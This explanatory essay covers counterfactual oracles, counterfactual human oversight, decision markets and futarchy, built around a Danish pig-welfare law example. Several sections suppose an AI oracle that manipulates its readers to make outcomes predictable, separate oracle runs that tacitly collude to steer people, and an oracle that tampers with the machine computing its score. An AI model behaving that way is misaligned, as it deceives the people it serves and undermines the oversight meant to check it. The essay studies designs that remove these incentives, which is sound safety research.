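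Even if only one forecast is self-consistent, it may not be the probability the ministry wanted. If Jens would approve with probability 0.5 without hearing a forecast, the public forecast of 0.6 is accurate, but only because hearing it raised his probability by 10 percentage points. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the ministry would need another reason to prefer one, such as evidence that people in the panel with that forecast had heard more of the arguments before making up their minds. Otherwise it has to withhold the forecast from people until they have decided.

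## Does scoring only unseen forecasts remove that influence?

If a ministry keeps every forecast sealed until Jens has decided, it can't influence him, but it has also paid for forecasts it can't use. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed sealing only a few forecasts, chosen at random, and scoring only those. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle here is an AI system that does nothing but answer questions, and they feared that a very capable one would choose answers that manipulate its readers. For Jens, the design works like this:

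1. The oracle reports a probability $x$ that he will approve of the pig law.
2. A random draw, which the oracle can't predict, decides whether to erase the report.
3. If the draw erases it, nobody reads $x$. Jens deliberates for two weeks, and a computer program then scores $x$ against his verdict.
4. Otherwise, the ministry shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then reads $x$.

Write $y$ for Jens's verdict, and let $I_E$ be 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. If we turn the Brier penalty into a reward, the oracle receives

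$$R=I_E\,\bigl[\,1-(x-y)^2\,\bigr].$$

Suppose, as before, that Jens approves with probability $0.3+0.5p$ after hearing a forecast $p$, and with probability 0.5 if he hears none. A forecaster scored on published forecasts did best by announcing 1, because that made Jens easier to predict. After an erasure, the oracle's expected penalty for reporting $x$ is $0.25+(x-0.5)^2$. Jens never hears $x$, so the oracle can't reduce the 0.25, and its best report is 0.5. Reporting 1 would double the expected penalty to 0.50. The oracle can't gain by manipulating the ministry either, because the ministry reads only the answers that aren't scored.

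The forecast describes what happens when nobody reads it, which may differ from what happens when somebody does. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to the sum of 70% of what it would have been and 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network learned only from rounds in which its forecast was erased instead of published. Its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in the rounds with published forecasts.

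An investor would consider that a serious defect, but the ministry wants to know what Jens would conclude by himself. The right answer is therefore 0.5, even though reading that forecast would raise his chance of approving to 0.55. Scoring only unseen forecasts also gives the ministry a single answer when forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each become accurate if announced.

### The independence condition

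Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, states what the design requires. Let $h_{n-1}$ be the history so far, $p_n$ the oracle's prediction, $o_n$ the next observation, and $e$ a message announcing an erasure. For every history, every observation and any two predictions $p_n$ and $p'_n$,

$$P(o_n\mid h_{n-1},e,p_n)=P(o_n\mid h_{n-1},e,p'_n).$$

Once a prediction has been erased, the chance of each outcome is the same whatever the prediction was. Jens must be as likely to approve after an erased prediction of 0.9 as after one of 0.1.

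The condition fails if a moderator has seen the forecast and lets it slip. It also fails if the ministry scores published forecasts, which is tempting when a panel is going to meet anyway and its verdict looks like free data. The damage depends on how many of the scored forecasts Jens has heard:

| Share of scored forecasts that Jens has heard | Oracle's best report |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.51 |
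| 50% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

An occasional leak does little harm. But if the ministry erases 2% of its forecasts and also scores the ones it publishes, the oracle may again score best by steering outcomes.

The 2017 design assumes an oracle that tries to maximize its reward. Paul Christiano asked whether a reward was necessary, and Armstrong's 2019 post shows that it isn't. A plain sequence predictor can estimate the next observation assuming the message $e$ comes first. The rewarded oracle has no incentive to influence the outcome because it earns nothing when people read its answer. The predictor has none either, because it estimates what happens when nobody has read the answer.

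Without that assumption, the predictor would have to look for a forecast that stays true once announced. Armstrong suggests comparing the two predictions to estimate how much the forecast could influence people. For Jens they would be 0.6 and 0.5, a gap of 10 points. But the ministry would have to check that the predictor really makes this distinction. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that training on historical data can produce several policies that fit the data equally well but may differ in whether they predict the real world or a counterfactual one.

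### Using the forecast in place of the panel

Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles. One entrant suggested asking how a citizens' assembly of 100 randomly selected people, like the Irish assembly that considered abortion, would vote on several versions of a law if none of them saw the answer. The oracle would lose points for each vote it predicted wrongly. The entrant thought the answer would be a good proxy for what a wise person would do, but that the question was better suited to testing an AI system than to making laws.

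That assembly would meet whether or not the draw erased the forecast. To save money, a ministry could instead convene a panel only after an erasure and otherwise use the forecast in place of a panel. This is a random audit in which the ministry draws its sample before anyone reads the forecasts and keeps the selected ones sealed until the panel has voted. If it published all the forecasts before drawing the sample, it would be scoring forecasts that its panels might have read.

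Sealing also causes delays. In an ordinary audit, the ministry can act on a forecast while the panel is still meeting. After an erasure it has to wait for the panel's verdict. Suppose a panel costs 10,000 dollars and takes 60 days to recruit and hold:

| Share of forecasts erased | Average panel cost per question | Average delay per question | Questions delayed by 60 days, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
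| 0.1% | $10 | 1.4 hours | 0.5 on average |
| 2% | $200 | 1.2 days | 10 |
| 10% | $1,000 | 6 days | 50 |

The average delay is short, but that doesn't help a minister whose urgent bill is one of the ten. The ministry could erase forecasts about urgent bills less often and pay more for each one it scores, but it can't exempt those bills altogether.

### Christiano's version

Christiano made a related proposal for supervising machines, described in *Human in counterfactual loop* on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles. Before each action, an autonomous system consults a human with a very small probability, such as 0.001%. Whether or not it consults anyone, it predicts what the human would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. A system that made a million decisions would consult a human about ten times, so the human could think for hours about each case, and a whole electorate could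 in principle take the human's place. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for Christiano to study the idea.

He connects this to ordinary machine learning in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers label a random subset of the cases a system handles, choosing each case only after the system has dealt with it. If the system can't predict their choices, the labelled cases can't differ noticeably from the others, so a system that behaves well on the labelled cases must also behave well on the rest. Dai (2019) explains in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that Armstrong's erasures serve the same purpose, because an erasure means that the developers have selected a round for training. Dai adds that the system's answer must not influence the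 label, which here is Jens's verdict.

Christiano also suggests recording the circumstances of a decision and testing whether an AI system or a human better predicts the result of a long deliberation. The ministry could do this in erased rounds by asking Jens for his quick answer on the first morning. If the oracle predicted people's final verdicts better than their own quick answers did, the ministry would have a reason to prefer the oracle's forecasts to an opinion poll.

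### Other forecasts that Jens has read

The independence condition covers only the erased prediction. Suppose two newspapers each run an oracle on the pig law, with separate draws and rare erasures. When one forecast is erased, Jens usually still reads the other. If the second oracle reports $z$, the first does best by reporting about $0.3+0.5z$, and the second's best report depends on the first's in the same way. Both settle at about 0.6, as an honest, openly published forecast would have, instead of at 0.5.

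Neither oracle gains by raising its forecast alone, but both would gain if they raised their forecasts together. If each reported 1, Jens would approve with probability 0.8 after reading either one, and each oracle's expected penalty would be 0.20 instead of 0.24. A participant in the *Contest* discussion worried that separate runs of an oracle might cooperate in this way, without exchanging messages, to make people easier to predict. The newspapers could prevent this by using one draw to erase both forecasts, but this would work only for oracles whose owners had agreed to share the draw.

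A ministry could create the same problem by itself. If it still wants a forecast after an erasure, it may ask a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this, because the first oracle might take this into account and predict what Jens would say after reading the second forecast. Another *Contest* participant proposed that after each erasure, people stop using oracles for the period the erased forecast was meant to cover, and buy "erasure insurance" against the loss. The pause would be bearable for a two-week deliberation, but for the panel of 2056 it would last thirty years.

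Forecasts from earlier rounds can also influence Jens. The history $h_{n-1}$ includes them, so the condition doesn't limit their effect on him. Suppose a forecaster exaggerates by 20 points on a question about transporting pigs. If the draw erases that forecast, the exaggeration adds 0.04 to her expected penalty. If it doesn't, people read the forecast and their later verdicts on sow stalls become more predictable, which cuts her best expected penalty on the sow stall question from 0.25 to 0.16. With a 2% erasure rate on both questions, the exaggeration adds 0.0008 to her average penalty on the first question and takes about 0.0018 off her average penalty on the second, so it lowers her total expected penalty.

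Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by ending the oracle's task after each round, so that it maximizes only its current score. The ministry can't make a person care only about the current score, but it could hire different people for related questions. Whether an AI system pursues later scores depends on its training. Dai argued that training on one round at a time should discourage a model from sacrificing its current score for later ones. Another researcher replied that training could still produce models that optimize for later rounds, because such models may be simpler or easier for training to find.

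Even if nobody tries to steer, people who have read farming forecasts for years will still use what they learned from them in the erased rounds. An oracle can then accurately predict what Danes conclude without today's forecast, but not what they would have concluded if the ministry had never published any forecasts.

### Who knows about the erasure?

Jens will probably realise that he is in an erased round, since the ministry has invited him to deliberate instead of publishing a forecast. He may think harder because his verdict counts, or resent being tested. Either way, he is reacting to the erasure and not to the number in the sealed forecast, so the oracle still can't use that number to influence his verdict. The oracle will predict the verdicts of people who know that their deliberation matters, and the ministry may well prefer those.

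One *Contest* entry would hide erasures from everyone until the end of a round, so that they don't affect earlier events. To copy this, the ministry would have to start a panel on every question and publish the surviving forecasts only after the panels had done most of their work, which would eliminate most of the savings.

The danger is greater if the oracle can tell which rounds are erased, because it could then write anything in the others. The ministry can prevent this by collecting the forecasts before a public lottery selects which rounds to erase. Arbital's page describes cryptographic randomness as probably unnecessary in practice, but the fact that it could be used shows that the protection needn't be expensive.

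### Deliberating without the oracle's help

In his *Contest* announcement, Armstrong concedes that the oracle's answer might not mean anything to us, because it is about a world we don't live in. The main difference for Jens is that he hasn't had the oracle's help in that world. Suppose the oracle has worked out from veterinary records that a new pen design prevents most of the wounds sows inflict on one another. If nobody tells Jens, he may conclude that stalls are necessary, and the oracle scores best by predicting that mistaken conclusion. Another entrant wanted to ask what he would think about a problem if he had ten years to consider it. If the forecast were erased, he would have to spend those ten years on the problem without its help.

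The ministry could ask a separate oracle about the pens, check its answer, and put the result in everyone's briefing before forecasting starts. This solves much of the problem where it is possible, but the ministry first has to know that the pens are worth asking about.

A more ambitious *Contest* entry would let the person deliberating in an erased round ask the oracle further questions. Those answers would also be subject to erasure. Dai asked whether the oracle might then choose its answer to a subquestion to make the main verdict easier to predict. If Jens asks about wounds and reads the reply, the oracle can influence him again.

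The entrant considered rewarding the oracle only when the draw also erased every answer to the subquestions, but then people would have to do all the work themselves. With three subquestions per deliberation and three levels of subquestions, one erased round would require $1+3+9+27=40$ deliberations. The entrant suggested making erasures more likely, or rewards larger, at deeper levels. Dai wondered what the subquestions added, and whether the oracle should simply predict what people would write down after thinking normally for a while.

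### Learning from a few erased rounds

At a 2% erasure rate, an oracle needs about 25,000 questions to learn from 500 verdicts. The developers must also leave rounds with published forecasts out of training. If they instead recorded a Brier penalty of zero for those rounds, a learning system could treat the published forecasts as perfect.

Christiano thinks a capable system could need very few consultations because it could draw on other evidence. On Arbital, he notes that someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them. He accepts that weaker systems may need frequent consultations, although many similar systems could share the results. A model that has read reports of past citizens' assemblies would already have some idea of how people deliberate. But the less the ministry tests its forecasts, the more it relies on a question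 about pigs resembling the questions in those reports.

More data would not settle every doubt about a very capable oracle. In the discussion of Dai's post, one commenter objected that a physical machine computes the score and the oracle might find a way to tamper with it. Christiano replied that ordinary training wouldn't reward a model for doing this, so the question is what kind of model the training produces. Dai came to think that the ministry would need a rather unnatural model, one that tries to predict the answer well while acting as if it had no influence on the answer, even if it did. Dai also warned that a model that only roughly imitates human reasoning might reproduce that reasoning with values that aren't human.

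Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a language model only on erased forecasts and checks whether it steers less than one trained on published forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested language models on questions that had already resolved, so the forecasts couldn't have influenced the outcomes, but there were no published forecasts for comparison. The network that predicted company profits doesn't test this either, because its training never rewarded it for influencing the companies.

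## What if only the chosen option is ever judged?

A ministry often wants forecasts because it has to choose between policies. Suppose it has time to pass only one law this year, either a ban on exporting live pigs or the rule giving every pig more space. For each law, it opens a market where traders forecast whether a randomly chosen Dane would endorse the law after living under it for two years and discussing it for two weeks. The ministry passes the law with the higher forecast, cancels the other market, and refunds its traders.

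This is a *decision market*, which uses a conditional forecast for each option to choose among them. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) divides it into the conditional markets and a decision rule that turns their forecasts into a choice. The ministry uses the simplest rule, which is to always take the option with the highest forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 and later made them the basis of futarchy, a form of government.

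### A lie that nobody scores

The markets currently give the export ban a 0.3 probability of endorsement and the space rule a 0.7 probability. Ida, a trader, knows that the ban's true probability is 0.6 and that the market is right about the space rule. The ministry pays traders according to how much they improve a forecast's Brier score.

| Ida's report for the ban | Ida's report for the space rule | Law passed | Her expected reward |
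|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | Space rule | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | Export ban | 0.09 |

If Ida is honest, the ministry passes the space rule and cancels the market on the ban, which is the only forecast she has improved. If she instead reports 0.59 for the space rule, the ban wins and she collects $(0.6-0.3)^2=0.09$ for correcting its forecast. She isn't penalized for lying because the ministry never finds out how many people would have endorsed the space rule. The country gets a law that 60% would endorse instead of one that 70% would.

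Another trader could raise the space rule back to 0.70 and expect to earn 0.0121 if the market then closed. But Ida would now expect to lose 0.0121, so she would lower it again, and whoever traded last would decide the law.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can make every trader in such a market want to be honest if the sponsor always takes the top option. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still calls using markets to make real decisions a hard problem in general.

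### Passing the worse law on purpose

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found a repair. The ministry gives every option some chance of being chosen, and divides each trader's score by the chance that the chosen option had. If option $k$ has probability $d_k$ and a trader's report on it has expected score $E_k$, she expects

$$\sum_k d_k\times\frac{E_k}{d_k}=\sum_k E_k .$$

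The probabilities cancel, so she gains nothing by changing them. She might as well be trading in two ordinary markets that both settle. Suppose the ministry passes the law with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time:

| | Ida is honest | Ida reports 0.59 for the space rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ministry passes the ban | 5% | 95% |
| Her expected gain if it does | 1.80 | 0.095 |
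| Her expected loss if it passes the space rule | 0 | 0.242 |
| Overall expected reward | 0.090 | 0.078 |

An honest report now scores better than a dishonest one, but this is guaranteed only for one report at a time, as in ordinary prediction markets. Someone who trades repeatedly might still mislead other traders early on and profit from their mistakes later.

The payments get large when an unlikely option is chosen. At 1,000 dollars per Brier point, moving the ban from 0.3 to 0.6 would normally earn Ida 330 dollars if the Dane endorsed it and lose her 270 if he didn't. If the ban had only a 5% chance of passing, those figures are 6,600 and 5,400, so she needs savings to cover a loss and the ministry needs a budget to cover her winnings. Chen and colleagues use the budget to set the minimum probability. A ministry with 6,600 dollars can't reduce the ban's chance below 5%, and getting it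 down to 1% would take 33,000. The required budget grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

The larger drawback is that the ministry must sometimes pass the worse law. If two laws have forecasts of 60% and 70%, passing the worse one 5% of the time lowers expected endorsement by only half a percentage point. With ten laws and a minimum chance of 5% for each, the favourite passes just 55% of the time, and the other nine may include some that almost everyone would reject. Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring formula makes honesty strictly best if any option has no chance of being chosen, so the ministry can't exempt those laws. It could leave them off the list, but then it would have no paid forecasts about them.

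A minister who draws the 5% ticket will also want to draw again. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who promises to hire the slower of two developers if a random draw picks that one is "simply not credible", and it's hard to see why a government would be more credible. If traders expect a second draw, Ida has her original problem again. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) also objects that the sponsor must select options it expects to be worse. Hudson adds that human decision-makers may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. His joint scoring rules avoid the lottery by making forecasters compete.

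All of these results assume traders don't care which law passes. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the counterexample of a hiring committee member who misreports a candidate's prospects to help her own favourite. In the repaired market, an animal charity that preferred the export ban could raise the ban's chance from 5% to 95% by telling Ida's lie, at an expected cost of about 12 dollars.

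### An adviser with a stake in the result

A ministry that will not deliberately pass a worse law could hire one adviser and always follow her recommendation. Scoring only her forecast for the recommended law would be a mistake, because she could make the better law look bad so that the ministry chose one whose result was easier to predict, like the forecaster in Hudson's hospital example.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* solves this by giving the adviser shares in the result. Suppose the ministry offers her 100 shares, each paying one dollar if the Dane endorses the law, at prices that rise from 1 cent to 1 dollar. If she recommends the space rule, each share is worth 70 cents to her, so she buys the ones that cost less and expects a profit of about 24 dollars. If she recommends the ban, each share is worth 60 cents to her, and she expects a profit of about 18 dollars.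 She therefore recommends the space rule, and the ministry can infer from the number of shares she buys that she gives the Dane a 0.7 probability of endorsing it. The prices must be the same whichever law she recommends.

For a yes/no question, we can get the same incentives by paying her a bonus of one point if the Dane endorses the law and subtracting her Brier penalty. With probability $p$ of endorsement and an honest report, she expects

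$$p-p(1-p)=p^2,$$

which is 0.49 for the space rule and 0.36 for the ban. The bonus makes her prefer the better law, and the penalty keeps her forecast for it honest.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, to avoid giving its adviser a reason to recommend the wrong option, a ministry can strictly reward her only for naming the best one and stating its expected value. If it also paid her to say whether townspeople and farmers would disagree about the space rule, she would favour laws on which such details were easy to predict. The ministry therefore learns only that she thinks the export ban is no better than the option she recommends.

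If the ministry has several advisers, it must also forbid them to bet against the law it chooses, because anyone who profits from the law's failure has a reason to get a bad law chosen. A sceptic can then decline to buy shares, but she can't profit from knowing that the others are too optimistic.

### What a price says about the choice itself

Even when traders aren't trying to mislead anyone, their prices can be a bad guide to what each law would cause. The blogger Dynomight shows this with two coins in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay a dollar for heads. When trading ends, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds the contracts on the other.

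Coin A is the better coin to flip, but a trader should pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get her money back. If they discover that it always lands heads, they will bid it up and she will win. If she is sure they will find out which it is, a contract on B is worth nearly a dollar to her.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, set up this market and promised to reveal what kind of coin B was a day before the market closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that B soon rose to 90% and extra markets meant to correct the price didn't bring it down. For the ministry, coin B could be a space rule whose merits depend on a veterinary study due next month. The forecast would be high because everyone expects the ministry to drop the rule if the study goes badly, so the forecast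 would mislead a minister who acted on it before the study appeared.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Robin Hanson accepts that these prices are biased. He blames news that arrives after traders set a price but before somebody decides. He advises deciding immediately after reading the prices and letting people with inside information trade. The prices in Bailey's market were indeed accurate by the time it closed.

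Dynomight's next version removes that comfort. Each day there is a one in thirty chance that the market closes at once and a one in thirty chance that B's nature becomes public, so either event is equally likely to come first. Let $U$ be the price of B while its nature is secret, and assume it is above A's 60 cents. Half the time the market closes first and B pays 59 cents on average. Otherwise B turns out to be good and pays a dollar, or turns out to be bad and traders get $U$ back:

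$$U=0.5\times0.59+0.5\,(0.59\times1+0.41\times U),\qquad\text{so}\qquad U\approx0.74 .$$

If the market closes early, the organiser flips the worse coin. With these numbers, that coin is worse by only one percentage point, but the same equation prices a trick coin with a 45% chance of being good at 62 cents, still above coin A. Hanson proposes holding a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option alongside the two coins. That seems right if the ministry can say when it might decide.

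One commenter on Dynomight's post argued that the market may still choose correctly even though it prices unlikely options too high. If you think a coin has a 40% chance of heads, and the market flips it only if its price exceeds 50 cents, you might pay 45 cents in the hope that others know something good about it. But you wouldn't push the price past 50 cents, because the coin would then be flipped and you'd expect to lose money. In Dynomight's second version, however, the market chooses wrongly, because B's price stays above A's while B's nature is secret.

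*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the problem remains even when the market decides by itself. In its example, someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. Traders think it wasteful, but they also think a market would approve it only if traders as a group believed the economy was strong. Contracts that pay out if the bull is approved are therefore worth more, and the bull gets built. This can happen only if traders still expect to learn something from the decision. If prices are public and the market decides on them at once, traders may have little left to learn. The post's main real-world evidence is from Ford, where traders overpriced unpopular car features in markets conditional on the company testing them. Traders may have assumed that a feature worth testing must have some merit. But the original researchers noted that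 Ford may have refunded some of those contracts, and the post calls the evidence limited.

Random choice can help here too, if the ministry also adjusts the payments. Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise adopt, which does less harm than randomly adopting bad ones. He says this should give good estimates of what happens without a change, but that estimates for adopted changes could still be biased. *Futarchy is parasitic* objects that flipping a coin for 5% of decisions leaves 95% of the distortion in place.

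The trick coin shows what the adjustment adds. Suppose everyone learns whether B always lands heads or always lands tails, and the organiser then flips the lower-priced coin 5% of the time. He flips B with probability 0.95 if it always lands heads and 0.05 if it always lands tails. B therefore lands heads on 96% of its flips, so an ordinary contract on B would still be worth 96 cents. If he divides scores by the probability of the flip, as Chen and colleagues recommend, each flip of an always-tails B counts nineteen times as much as a flip of an always-heads B, and a forecaster's best report for B is 0.59.

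Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can make traders bid their true beliefs if the organiser always cancels bets on options below a certain price. This fits Chen and colleagues' theorem. Traders can't be paid for what they know about a law in circumstances where the ministry would never pass it.

### Laws that win over their own judges

Now suppose the ministry has paid for the lottery, and its forecasts are honest and causal. They correctly predict that 60% of Danes would endorse the export ban after living under it, and that 70% would endorse the space rule after living under that. The people who give those verdicts will have spent two years getting used to one law or the other, and people often come to approve of what they have.

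Here is what different groups might say after the same two weeks of discussion:

| Share who would endorse | People who have lived under neither law | People who have lived under the ban | People who have lived under the space rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export ban | 55% | 60% | 45% |
| Space rule | 40% | 35% | 70% |

A decision market compares support for each law among people who have lived under it, which is 60 for the ban and 70 for the space rule, and chooses the space rule. People who have lived under neither law prefer the ban, and so do people who have lived under the ban. The space rule wins because support for it rises by 30 points once it is in force, while support for the ban rises by 5.

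That rise may be a good reason to choose it. Jens might have expected pork to become unaffordable and found that it didn't, or visited a farm and seen that the pigs fought less. Or he may have stopped noticing the price and forgotten that he objected. In both cases the forecast is 0.7 and a trader who predicts the verdict correctly earns the same amount.

Randomising doesn't distinguish these cases. It lets the ministry learn, over many decisions, what people say about each law after living under it, which fills in the 60 and the 70. But in both cells the law has shaped the people judging it, however often the ministry draws lots. Any one national law also gets only one draw, so the ministry sees only one of the two figures.

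Paying an adviser in shares could make matters worse, because changing the people who judge a proposal is often one of the easier ways to get it endorsed. A third proposal might combine the space rule with school lessons praising it, after which 95% would endorse it. An adviser who owns shares in endorsement would recommend this proposal and forecast 0.95, without breaking any rule or misleading anyone. Hudson notes that rewarding an adviser by the decision-maker's utility can fail when the outcome changes the utility function or the decision-maker's ability to report it.

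### Asking about the law that nobody passed

The ministry can still convene a panel on a law it hasn't passed, so with two panels it can learn both the 55 and the 40 before it passes either law. Or it can convene one panel and toss a fair coin to decide which law the panel considers, regardless of the market's forecasts and of which law it then passes. This is a random audit with a fixed rate of 50% for each law, so a forecaster can't improve her chance of being scored by making one law look bad. The ministry doesn't have to pass a worse law to keep the forecasters honest, and it needs to scale payments by two instead of twenty.

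However, traders would have to predict the panel's verdict, which is a different question from the one the ministry started with. Panel members would be judging from a description of how much space a pig would get and what pork might cost, and they might misjudge how much either would matter to them. If the ministry asks them to imagine having lived under the law for two years, they are forecasting their own later opinions, and nobody will check those forecasts either if the law doesn't pass.

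The timing of the panel also matters. People who had lived under neither law would have given the ban 55%, but a panel that meets two years after the space rule passed would give it 45%. The ministry would then be relying on people who are used to the chosen law to compare it with the rejected one. It should hold the hypothetical deliberations before it announces a decision, and keep a record of the results.

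The ministry will later have both figures for the law that passes. It will see that endorsement of the space rule was 40% beforehand and 70% after two years. But it can't assume that support for the ban would also have risen by 30 points, because people may adapt more easily to one law than to another.

The ministry can, however, investigate the 30 points. Suppose it gives a panel in a place that never had the space rule the evidence from two years under it on prices, farm closures and injuries to pigs. If endorsement there rises from 40% to 62%, facts that anyone could have read account for 22 of the 30 points. The other 8 might come from experience that no briefing can convey, from habit, or from differences between the two populations. If the facts explained only 2 of the 30 points, the ministry would have good reason to distrust the 70%, even if every forecaster had predicted it exactly.

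## Can a society vote on values and bet on beliefs when the bets concern values?

A decision market can compare the export ban with the space rule only after someone has chosen a measure for comparing them. In futarchy, voters make that choice through their elected representatives. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) proposes that these representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement, while markets estimate how each proposed policy would affect it. A policy becomes law if the markets clearly estimate that it would raise the measure.

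Robin Hanson would start with a measure of welfare close to GDP. One simple version averages the square root of GDP over all future years, counting each year a few percent less than the one before. Legislators could add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality or happiness, and could give weight to foreigners and animals.

Suppose the Danish measure gives the country a score $W$ between 0 and 1. While the space rule is under consideration, traders exchange two assets. One pays $W$ dollars if the rule passes, the other pays one dollar if it passes, and both pay nothing if it fails. If the rule has a 40% chance of passing and traders expect a score of 0.62 if it does, the first asset is worth 24.8 cents and the second 40. The price of the first in units of the second is

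$$\frac{0.4\times0.62}{0.4}=0.62 ,$$

so the chance of passing cancels out. Another pair of assets gives the expected score if the rule fails. If that is 0.57, the rule becomes law, provided the gap is wide enough and lasts. These prices are still open to the lies and selection effects that trouble other decision markets.

### Why voters keep the values

Hanson thinks democracies fail mainly because they ignore what somebody already knows. Voters who don't understand import quotas can elect politicians who support them, and no single voter suffers much for the mistake. Traders who are wrong lose money, so people who know they are ignorant have a reason to stay out of the market.

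He offers less argument for voting on values. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy aggregates both values and information, that it handles information badly, and that he would "leave the value part alone". In his paper, he adds that if values change slowly and take less expertise to judge, the voting half of the system can be slower and less expert than today's democracies.

The split between voting and betting also limits the influence of the rich. The owner of a pork company can profit from trading on the space rule only by predicting $W$ well. Hanson argues that even selfish, wealthy traders would approve policies that hurt the rich if they expected those policies to raise $W$, because each trader has little influence over policy but a lot over his own winnings. If people could also buy changes to the definition of $W$, the owner would have an incentive to buy one that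 favored the company.

### When the measure is reflective endorsement

Now suppose the legislature defines $W$ as the share of a citizens' panel that, after two weeks of informed discussion in 2030, endorses the way Denmark runs its farms.

In one sense, traders are still betting on a fact. The panel will meet and vote, and Jens has no special knowledge of what a hundred strangers will conclude. He may not know what he would conclude himself. The reasons for trusting traders about import quotas apply here too. Hanson includes measures of this kind. To capture the beauty and comfort of city centres, he would have several independent commissions rank them and put the median ranking into each city's welfare score.

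But the legislature also had to decide that two weeks is enough, who addresses the panel, and whether its members visit a farm. Suppose traders forecast these results:

| Procedure | Expected endorsement with the space rule | Expected endorsement without it | Rule passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of talks | 0.58 | 0.61 | No |
| Two weeks of talks and a farm visit | 0.62 | 0.57 | Yes |

All four forecasts may be accurate, but they don't settle whether people ought to see a farm before they judge one. No trader can make money by being right about that, so voters should decide it.

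The two readings are compatible, since voters can choose the procedure and traders can forecast its result. But legislators can also use the forecasts to see which procedure will give them the law they want. Hanson foresaw a cruder version, in which representatives who want a road add a large bonus for building it to the welfare measure. He would have courts strike down such definitions, and he thinks at worst the system would revert to something like ordinary democracy. A court can recognise a clause about a road, but a farm visit included in the procedure is easy to defend on its merits. Legislators would find it harder to rig the procedure if they had to choose a single one for all laws before any law was proposed.

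Critics doubt the public would really make this choice. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a few parties may settle the values built into a futarchy decision, even if members approve those values in a routine vote. Voters also can't choose a measure on values alone. Hanson suggests that people who want to change a measure should point to real or hypothetical choices that the new version would get right and the old one wrong. This is sensible, but voters would need to know what each measure would lead to. People who misunderstand import quotas may also misjudge a measure that would lead to quotas. In *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, Hanson accepts that legislators would make errors in defining welfare.

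### Betting on a measure that voters can change

Hanson's main protection against such errors is a second market that can veto policies. A policy that would raise welfare as defined today still fails if traders clearly expect it to lower welfare as defined a year from now. Suppose a trader notices that the panels never hear from farmers. She can bet that the legislature will correct this within the year and that the corrected panels would reject the space rule, which makes her bet one on a later vote about values. He concedes that this may give more power to representatives who privately know which changes are coming.

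If next year's definition is better because people have had time to find mistakes, the definition in ten years may be better still, and there is no obvious place to stop. Hanson considers a similar chain for a practical reason. A measure that covers the whole future would never be complete, so he suggests defining total welfare as a combination of this year's welfare and total welfare as the country will define it next year. Write $w_t$ for the score in year $t$ under that year's definition, and $\beta$ for the weight on the future:

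$$V_t=(1-\beta)\,w_t+\beta\,V_{t+1}.$$

Substituting ten times gives

$$V_0=(1-\beta)\,(w_0+\beta w_1+\dots+\beta^{9}w_9)+\beta^{10}V_{10}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.97, today's definition carries only 3% of the weight, and the definitions in force from the tenth year onwards carry 74%. This chain causes no mathematical problem, because each year adds a real measurement and the unmeasured remainder shrinks. But if today's measure consisted entirely of next year's verdict, $\beta$ would be 1 and the equation would reduce to $V_t=V_{t+1}$. Any constant satisfies that equation, so traders would have only one another's guesses to predict.

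Even when the sum is well defined, a policy can win by changing the voters. Suppose Denmark would score 0.60 every year if nothing changed. An expensive campaign in schools, praising the present pens, would lower the score to 0.55. It would also have an even chance of producing a legislature that, after ten years, adopts a more lenient measure on which the same country scores 0.80. With the campaign, total welfare is

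$$0.26\times0.55+0.74\times(0.5\times0.80+0.5\times0.55)\approx0.64 ,$$

so the markets would approve it.

Hanson would forbid policies that substantially and systematically affect how the country defines or measures welfare. This rule would block a bill to rewrite the statistics. But when the measure is what people endorse on reflection, schools, broadcasting and the price of pork all affect the result. Courts would have to decide which influences on people's judgment are legitimate, which is itself a question about values.

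### Does one vote end the regress?

The legislature could write a single procedure into the constitution and forbid anyone to amend it. This would stop the regress in the sense that a panel that actually meets would settle every bet, and traders would no longer have to predict how later voters will redefine welfare.

Fixing the reflection procedure after the first vote would make any mistakes in that vote permanent. If the procedure left out farmers, nobody could add them. Officials would still choose the speakers each time, so the procedure could change in practice while its text stayed the same. And if 80% of the panel members said after two weeks that this was a poor way to reflect, it would be odd to treat their verdict on farming as authoritative but ignore their verdict on the procedure.

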